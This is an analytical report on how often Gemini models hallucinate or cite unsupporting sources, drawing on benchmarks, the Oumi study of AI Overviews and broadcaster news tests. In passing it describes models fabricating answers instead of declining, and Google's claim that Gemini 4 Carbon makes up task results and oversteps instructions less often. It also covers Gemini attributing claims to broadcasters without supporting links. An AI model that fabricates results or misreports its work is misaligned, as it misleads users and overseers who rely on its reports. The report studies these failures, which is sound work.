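Vectara, which sells tools for reducing hallucinations, runs a hallucination leaderboard for summaries. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* takes the figure in its title from the October 2025 leaderboard. On version 1 of FACTS Grounding, the experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash failed on 16.4% of the examples, more than 20 times the leaderboard rate. Some of those failures were the judges' mistakes, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference in tasks. A model has less reason to add anything when writing a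 plain summary than when answering a user's question about a long legal or medical text.

The 0.7% is therefore not a general hallucination rate for Gemini. It also can't be compared with Vectara's newer scores to show a trend, because Vectara has since changed its data set.

### What an 88% hallucination rate means

The most widely quoted hallucination rates for Gemini come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, which models answer from memory (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences.

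According to Artificial Analysis' launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), even a model that can search needs some remembered knowledge to search for the right thing. If a programmer asks about "MCP", the model should look up the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model without that knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

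Let *N* be the number of questions, *C* the number a model gets right and *W* the number it gets wrong. The remaining responses are partial answers or admissions that the model doesn't know. The benchmark has three measures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{N-C}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{C-W}{N}$$

The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model stated something false instead of declining, so a rate of 100% would mean that it never declined. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is 0 when right and wrong answers are equally common.

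Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% and, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, a net score of 13. Together, these figures imply an accuracy of about 54%. Out of 100 questions, it answered about 54 correctly, 41 wrongly and 5 or 6 partly or not at all. The 88% is the 41 wrong answers as a share of the 46 questions it didn't get right. That is a poor result, but it means the model answered about 41% of these deliberately hard questions wrongly, not 88%.

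The same behavior appears on FACTS Parametric, where Gemini 3 Pro declined fewer than 2% of the questions. By the formula above, its hallucination rate on that test would be about 93%, even though it had the highest accuracy of all 15 models.

TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The model's accuracy was almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, so it too must have given a little over 40 wrong answers per 100 questions.

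Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better at declining to answer. At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis reported the hallucination rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku, the best model, as 28% in one place and 26% in another, and said it was less than a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was therefore roughly 80% or higher, so Gemini 3 Pro's 88% was no clear improvement.

But Gemini 3 Pro did give fewer wrong answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its accuracy was 14 points above that of Grok 4, the previous leader, which had ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy must therefore have been below about 40%, and it must have given about 47 or more wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with Gemini 3 Pro's 41. A model that learns more facts makes fewer errors even if it still guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but the hallucination rate doesn't measure this improvement.

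### Gemini 3.1 Pro guesses less

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released as a preview in February 2026, the opposite happened. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 points, from 88% to 50%. Accuracy was 53%, about the same as before, and the net score rose by 17. These figures, which all belong to the same version of the test, give the following results per 100 questions, with rounding:

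| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 53 |
| Wrong | 41 | 24 |
| Declined or partly answered | 6 | 24 |
| Hallucination rate | 88% | 50% |
| Net score | 13 | 30 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro leaving unanswered questions that Gemini 3 Pro would have answered wrongly. Of the full answers Gemini 3.1 Pro did give, 31% were wrong, down from 43% for Gemini 3 Pro.

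A model can lower its hallucination rate just by declining to answer more often, without getting any better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro left about 18 more questions unanswered than Gemini 3 Pro did. If these had been a random sample of the questions it would otherwise have attempted, it would have lost about 10 correct answers, but it lost only about one. Either it was fairly good at identifying its doubtful answers, or it had learned enough new facts to make up for the correct answers it lost by declining.

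Small differences on this leaderboard are unreliable because the scores change between copies of the page. In a copy from March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed accuracies of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose score had risen 2 points in a month. The same copy listed a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus, which looks like an error, since the launch announcement had reported 48%. But changes like Gemini 3.1 Pro's are far too small to explain a fall of 38 points.

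A stronger reason for caution is that Gemini 3.1 Pro's recent tendency to decline questions didn't appear on every test. It declined or only partly answered about 24% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, but declined only 2% on SimpleQA Verified when Epoch AI asked the questions without special instructions. The AA-Omniscience questions are harder, which accounts for some of the gap, but the wording of the prompt can also change how often a model declines. The 50% rate therefore shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro can decline questions under one set of conditions, but not that it does so as often when someone simply asks it a question.

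The change barely shows in the FACTS tests because they rank models by accuracy. In the Aggregate Digest's March 2026 listing, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rates on Search and Parametric were both about 11% lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, a modest gain close to the margins of error. On Grounding, it ranked below GPT-5.2, which scored 76%, so it was at most 2 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's old score.

### Gemini 4 on a harder set of questions

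Google followed these models in autumn 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon and, about two weeks later, the more capable Gemini 4 Carbon. By then Artificial Analysis had halved the AA-Omniscience benchmark to 3,000 questions in version 1.1, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the company removed saturated questions, meaning those that no longer separate the models, and that most net scores fell as a result.

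In an invented example, a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its accuracy is 60%, its hallucination rate 50% and its net score 40. If the testers then remove 30 easy questions that the model had answered correctly, it has 30 right, 20 wrong and 20 declined out of 70. Accuracy drops to 43% and the net score to 14, but the hallucination rate stays at 50% because its calculation excludes correct answers.

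Net scores from version 1 and version 1.1 aren't comparable. The hallucination rate should be less sensitive to the version change, but measuring how much less would require running the same models on both versions. Without that comparison, an exact figure for the improvement from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 would be falsely precise.

On version 1.1, Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 4%, and Carbon has the second lowest, at 11%. One news site reported 4.2% for Carbon, but the testers' own page lists 11%, so the 4.2% is probably Argon's rate. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model "least likely to hallucinate" in its headline. That claim is based on Carbon's net score of 54, the highest on the list, not on its hallucination rate.

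The published figures allow a rough estimate of the results on 100 questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is a useful comparison because it has the highest accuracy. Argon's net score isn't among the top three, so it is at most 46, the third-place score, which puts an upper limit on Argon's accuracy.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | at most 49 | 59 | 68 |
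| Wrong | 2 or 3 | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or partly answered | at least 49 | 37 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 4% | 11% | 69% |
| Net score | at most 46 | 54 | 46 |

Argon achieves its 4% by leaving about half or more of the questions without a full answer. Compared with Carbon, it gives two or three fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also at least nine fewer correct ones. Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That might be true for drug doses but probably isn't for most office work.

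Carbon's result is more impressive because it combines few errors with a lot of knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 answers nine more questions correctly but also gives 17 more wrong answers. It would score higher than Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a correct one.

Developers could have trained their models on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis made public when it launched the benchmark. The scores don't suggest that this happened on a large scale. Across 86 models, net scores on the public questions of version 1.1 averaged 0.2 points lower than on the private ones, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. The average could still hide an advantage for a single model, and this comparison can't show whether a developer trained its model to decline any question that looks like the ones in the test.

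### Google's own claims for Gemini 4

Google's evidence that Gemini 4 states fewer falsehoods is thin. According to Tom's Hardware, Google claims that Carbon "cuts unsupported claims in its responses twice as much as" Argon. This could mean that Carbon makes half as many unsupported claims as Argon, or that its reduction from an older model is twice as large as Argon's. If the older model made 20 unsupported claims per 100 responses and Argon made 16, Carbon would make 8 under the first reading and 12 under the second. Google probably means the first, but the article doesn't give a starting rate or describe the test.

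The claim is probably about a different behavior from the one AA-Omniscience measures, so it need not conflict with Carbon's higher hallucination rate on that benchmark. According to the same article, Google says that Carbon tends to leave an action undone rather than make up a result or gloss over missing evidence, and that it oversteps its instructions 26% less. This describes how a model reports on its own work, for example whether it really ran a calculation or found a document. Carbon could be more honest than Argon about such work and still guess more often at facts such as the date of a court ruling.

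Google DeepMind's page on Gemini 4 compares Carbon and Argon with three competitors on 17 benchmarks, none of which is a dedicated test of factuality. The Gemini 3 Pro page included both the FACTS Score and SimpleQA Verified. The closest thing to one on the new page is Artificial Analysis' general index, in which AA-Omniscience has a 15% weight. The page therefore doesn't show whether Gemini 4 has reversed Gemini 3 Pro's decline in performance on documents.

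The page does quote satisfied customers. Kepler, a financial analysis company, found for example that Gemini 4 matched its analysts' reference models on more than 99% of figures. Such results are encouraging for financial analysis, but Google chose the quotations, and the page doesn't give the number of figures Kepler checked or Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on them.

The models with low hallucination rates are also ones that many people don't use. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, notes that the free version of Gemini and the AI features in Google Search run on a cheaper model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Argon is missing from the line-up that Google presented on 18 November 2026 with another new model, Gemini 4 Neon. Results for a large model are a poor guide to a small one from the same family. On FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Flash was less than half as accurate as Gemini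 2.5 Pro.

### What caused the improvement?

Google hasn't published enough to link these gains to particular research, so outsiders can only ask which explanations fit the scores. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article on the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro, notes that the company disclosed few details of how it trained the model. The Gemini 4 page describes safeguards against misuse but not how Google taught the models to decline to answer.

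The most likely explanation for the change from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is that the newer model stored more facts. It answered more questions correctly on three tests of memory and was no more likely to decline to answer. This agrees with Yona and colleagues, who argue that most gains on short factual questions have come from models storing more facts. Size may be part of the reason. Artificial Analysis found that larger models tend to have higher accuracy but not always a better net score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's advantage over Gemini 2.5 Flash is much bigger when answering from memory (32.5 points) than from documents (4.3 points). More training data or better use of it could have the same effect, and nobody outside Google can separate these causes from size without knowing how large the models are.

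Gemini 3.1 Pro needs a different explanation, because its accuracy stayed the same while its wrong answers fell by more than 40%. Google probably changed something in the later stages of training, where developers teach a model when to decline to answer. Google had already described the goal of teaching models to hedge in its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro still guessed nearly every time. The improvement in early 2026 therefore came from either a better method or a greater effort.

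Test scoring might have encouraged that effort. AA-Omniscience, released in November 2025, penalizes wrong guesses, much as Kalai and colleagues propose. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out three months later. The current version of Artificial Analysis's general index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination 5%. With those weights, a guess by a model at Carbon's level raises the index only if it has a better than 58% chance of being right.

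Google lists that index first in its table for Gemini 4, so it has a reason to care about the penalty. But the timing is only circumstantial evidence, because Google may have started the work long before the benchmark existed. Users' complaints about made-up answers would have been reason enough to do it.

It is even harder to say whether any of the published methods contributed. An entailment reward, for example, should mainly help a model stick to the documents it is given, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse at that. Conformal abstention would make a model decline more questions, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but so would many simpler methods, including a penalty for wrong answers during training. To settle the question, Google would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in the method and publish both sets of scores. Gekhman and colleagues ran this kind of controlled comparison in their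 study of new facts in fine-tuning, but it would be far more expensive with a model the size of Gemini.

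## How accurate and well sourced are Gemini's answers in Google's products?

In early 2026, AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results, answered about nine out of ten short factual questions correctly. But the passages they linked to fully supported fewer than half of those correct answers. On news questions in 2025, the Gemini app made serious factual errors about as often as competing assistants but had far more sourcing problems. These results predate Gemini 4.

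### From a model to a product

A model test sends a fixed prompt to a named version of a model, but when someone types a question into Google, the product first searches the web. A Gemini model then writes an answer from the results, and links appear beside it. The search can return an unreliable page, the model can misread a reliable one, and a link can lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim.

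Outsiders often can't tell which model produced an answer. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* suggests that Google Search was probably running a weaker Flash version of Gemini 3 in early 2026. Digital Today's *Google AI Overviews wrong 1 in 10 answers* adds that accuracy can vary more if one service uses different models for different queries. Results for one Google product also don't apply to another. *Can you trust AI?*, from the British consumer organization Which?, compared AI Overviews with the Gemini chatbot on the same questions and found that they don't work alike.

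### The AI Overviews study

Google says that 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, to measure the overviews' accuracy. Oumi searched Google for the 4,326 questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The newspaper's article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that 85% of the answers were accurate in October, with Gemini 2, and 91% in February, with Gemini 3. It also reports that the linked websites didn't fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February.

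*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, shows that the results rest on far fewer than 4,326 answers. Oumi could assess only 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews, because it kept an overview only if every link pointed to a specific passage on a web page and Oumi's software could find that passage. Of the 1,609 overviews, 1,472 were correct, and the linked passages fully supported 630 of the correct ones.

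The comparison of sourcing between the two rounds uses just 158 questions, the ones that produced a usable overview both times:

| Result on the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

So the 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 overviews, though the newspaper mistakenly called them shares of the correct ones. Among correct answers only, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%, an increase that is unlikely to be chance even with so few questions. Accuracy on these questions rose by about eight answers, which could be chance.

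The 85% and 91% come from larger groups, but neither account gives the size of the October group. If producing a usable overview in one round made a question no more or less likely to produce one in the other, the 158 shared questions would suggest about 425 usable overviews in October. With a group that size, the 6-point gain would still be somewhat larger than chance easily explains.

Oumi also counted individual claims. The 1,609 overviews contained 4,876, about three each, and the linked passages supported 67% of them. As on FACTS Grounding, one unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer, so the result for whole answers looks much worse. Unsupported claims may still be true. Oumi checked only whether the answer to the question was true, not whether the other facts in the overview were.

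### How a linked answer goes wrong

The newspaper's examples show several different failures. In one, the search found poor evidence. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. The answer linked to a Facebook post that didn't give a date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

In another case, the search found the right source but the model gave the wrong answer. Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma among its inductees, but the overview said there was no record of his induction. The Decoder describes a similar error about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found the right tourism page but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

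An overview can also match its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in which he beat other technology journalists. A day later, Google's overview listed him first among the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited the championship. This overview would pass an attribution test such as AIS, which doesn't consider whether the source is reliable. Google told the newspaper that its protections block the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples come from searches people wouldn't actually make.

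Across 5,380 cited sources, Facebook was the second most common and Reddit the fourth. These citations raise doubts about the quality of the evidence, but they don't explain the errors. The overviews cited Facebook only slightly more often in inaccurate answers (7%) than in accurate ones (5%).

### Google's objections

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and that its questions don't reflect what people search for.

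The first objection affects the error rate more than the rest of the study. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. If Google answered all of those correctly and Oumi marked those answers wrong, they would account for about a third of the 9% error rate. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's cleaned version, SimpleQA Verified. That difference is small for a model that answers from memory and gets a quarter or more of the questions wrong, but large for a product that gets 9% wrong. The same faulty questions were in both rounds, though, so they don't explain the rise in accuracy, and they have little bearing on whether a linked passage supports a claim.

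Google is also right that the 9% error rate doesn't apply to all searches. The newspaper multiplied it by Google's 5 trillion searches a year and got tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This assumes that every search produces an overview and that the average search is as hard as the SimpleQA questions, which OpenAI chose because its models had trouble with them.

But SimpleQA is also easier than real searches in one way, because its answers don't change. In the newspaper's opening example, a man asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview replied that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it. No SimpleQA question would expose that kind of error, so we can't tell from the study whether the error rate for everyday searches is higher or lower than 9%.

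Good search systems now get most SimpleQA questions right. Fan, Delsad and colleagues, who created the HalluHard benchmark, cite 90% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. By that standard, 91% is respectable but not leading. The Decoder points out that the study doesn't address whether people would find more correct answers from ordinary search results.

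### How good was Oumi's checker?

Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether answers were correct and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the linked passages supported them. People then checked a small sample. According to Webb, none of HallOumi++'s judgments on 25 accurate overviews were false positives, and about 3% were false negatives.

Twenty-five overviews are too few to measure the checker's error rate well, but the main finding, that more than half of correct answers contain an unsupported claim, would hold even if that rate were fairly high. If the checker wrongly flagged 4% of supported claims, it would fail about 12% of the three-claim overviews that deserved to pass. Correcting for this lowers the share of correct answers with an unsupported claim from 57% to about 52%.

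A bigger problem is that the checker had only the linked passage and the page's title and address, not the rest of the page. Webb acknowledges that Google may use other text on the page or sources it doesn't list. The checker could therefore mark a claim as unsupported when the evidence is elsewhere on the page, much as SAFE misses evidence that Google's snippets leave out. Oumi tested only the passages, so its results don't fully support the newspaper's statement that the linked websites didn't back the answers. Still, the test is a reasonable measure of how easily someone can verify an answer, because a reader who clicks the link lands on that passage.

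The increase between the two rounds could also come from longer answers. Comparing the number of claims per overview in October and February would help settle this. The result does resemble Gemini 3 Pro's on the FACTS tests, where the model got better at finding answers and worse at staying within a document. But Search was probably running a different model, so the resemblance is only weak support.

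Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly, because Oumi hasn't released HallOumi++. Oumi also sells tools for building such checkers and benefits from attention to the study. The shortage of supported answers is too large to dismiss for that reason, but I would want a second group to read the full pages before I relied on the exact figures.

### A real source that doesn't support the claim

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because it exists but doesn't contain the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures these failures separately. One of its examples is a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", citing the paper by Wei and colleagues. The paper exists and the citation is correct, but SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change.

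HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources. A second language model generates two follow-up questions from the conversation, for three turns in total. For the first three subjects, a judge model extracts up to five claims from each response, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. For programming, it checks for invented software packages and functions, and a single one fails the whole response.

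On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the source was real and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. SAFE agreed with them 81.8% of the time on the second question. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

These are the hallucination rates for Gemini and two competitors, in percent:

| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
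|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.5 | 52.0 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 48.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 when both had to cite from memory. This is an unnatural task, since few people could name the right page of a medical guideline without looking it up. A comparison with search turned on would be more useful, but Fan and colleagues left Gemini out of theirs because their judge couldn't open the links that Google's search tool returned. The 61.9% figure therefore doesn't measure how Gemini performs in a product that searches first.

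In HalluHard, search cut GPT-5.2's share of claims with a bad reference on research questions from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with content the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern, though its content improved more. AI Overviews get their links from a search engine, so most of the linked pages should exist. The HalluHard results suggest that writing only what those pages support is harder.

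In a conversation, a model can also repeat its earlier mistakes. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response came up again in later ones, because the earlier mistakes remain in the model's input. An AI Overview that answers a single query avoids this problem, but a long exchange in the Gemini app may not.

### Gemini on the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the largest test of the Gemini app rated by people instead of judge models. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran it with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists rated 2,709 responses. Gemini's default model at the time was 2.5 Flash.

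| Share of responses with a significant issue | Gemini | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 76% | 36% | 37% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 72% | 24% | 15% | 15% |

All four assistants, including Gemini, had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their responses, so the 76% does not mean that Gemini gets three out of four news questions wrong. Only about 4% of Gemini's responses had a significant issue but none with sourcing.

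Gemini had two main sourcing problems. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its responses, and in 54% it credited a broadcaster without a link that supported the attribution. No other assistant did the latter in more than 4% of cases. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini offered a breakdown "according to CBC News", but none of its five links led to CBC. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio segment as evidence and linked to a video from a British newspaper.

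The wording of the questions may have caused part of this. Each one began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster instead of finding its articles. Gemini might credit sources falsely less often without such a request, so the 72% could be too high for ordinary use. However, the other three assistants received the same request and handled it much better.

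The raters also had a stake in the results, since they were judging how AI companies use their employers' work, and the report calls for publishers to have more control over that use. This could have made all the scores harsher, but it doesn't explain why Gemini did so much worse than the others.

Gemini had improved in some respects since a smaller BBC test in December 2024. In that test, 45 BBC journalists reviewed answers to 100 news questions, as The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* describes. Among the BBC's responses alone, the share of Gemini's answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25% between the two rounds, and the share with too little context fell from 36% to 5%. Gemini refused to answer 12 times in the first round and never in the second, so the gain in accuracy didn't come from avoiding hard questions.

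The rate of sourcing problems in Gemini's answers was 47% for the BBC, hardly changed from before. The much higher rate across all broadcasters suggests that Gemini cited some organizations less reliably than others. Language may be one reason, since Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots, found that they relied heavily on English-language sources even for news in other languages.

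The broadcasters don't seem to have published a later round, but Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, released a related test in May 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and almost 52% of Grok's did. If each chatbot answered the same number of election questions, the other three averaged about 31%. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so these figures aren't comparable with the journalists' ratings.

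### The same question on another day

AI Overviews can give a right and a wrong answer to the same search seconds apart, according to the newspaper. Testing each question once can still provide an estimate of average accuracy, but it can't show how often the answer will change when someone repeats a search.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* in October 2026. For ten weeks from mid-July, it asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes gave outdated information as current, or stated a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

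TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, describes some of the errors. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models correctly named the 2025 women's European Championship on some days but answered 2022 on others. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

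Gemini made a more unusual mistake about how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. It took a total of 14,526 arrivals up to 1 August and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July, which left 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included arrivals on 1 August. Both source figures could be real and properly linked, so checking them would not reveal the error. The official half-year figure would have been safer than the model's own calculation.

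In an earlier trial, the charity Full Fact used a developer channel to test how chatbots judged false claims. A Google spokesperson objected that the test had reached outdated Gemini models that don't represent how most people use AI, and said that Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them on the Gemini website. The objection is reasonable, because a model without the product's search and settings may behave differently. But Full Fact points out that outsiders can't tell which version the apps run. Google could fix this by stating the version with each answer.

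Answering consistently is hard even when the questions are easy. A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row. Google DeepMind now has a test of this called Humanity's First Exam. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a competitor's model led with 92.4% in December 2026. Because the exam tests models, it doesn't capture changes in search results or in the model behind a product.

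### Can users catch the errors?

Google advises people in small print under AI Overviews to double-check the responses, and it has built tools that can help. Grounding with Google Search lets developers have a Gemini model search before it answers. It returns the search queries, the links and a record of which parts of the answer go with which link. Developers can use this record to put a citation next to each sentence, but it doesn't guarantee that the cited page supports the sentence.

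In 2023, Google added a double-check button to its chatbot, then called Bard. The button runs a web search on statements in a finished answer. It highlights a statement in green if it finds similar content, and in orange if it finds different content or nothing relevant. Orange is therefore ambiguous in the same way as SAFE's "not supported". Green can also mislead, because a search about the hot-dog championship could easily find Germain's own post.

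Such cues help only if people act on them. The Open Data Institute reports that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or trust the system more than themselves, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. In Forum AI's test, the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. Neither study tested Google's button. A direct test would give participants answers with known errors, show the highlights to half of the participants, and count how many errors each group caught.

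Oumi's figures suggest one reason checking the links may not help much. About 33% of all claims in AI Overviews were unsupported, and most of these (29 of the 33 percentage points) were in overviews that answered the question correctly. Someone who distrusted every overview with an unsupported claim would mostly reject correct answers, and might soon stop checking.
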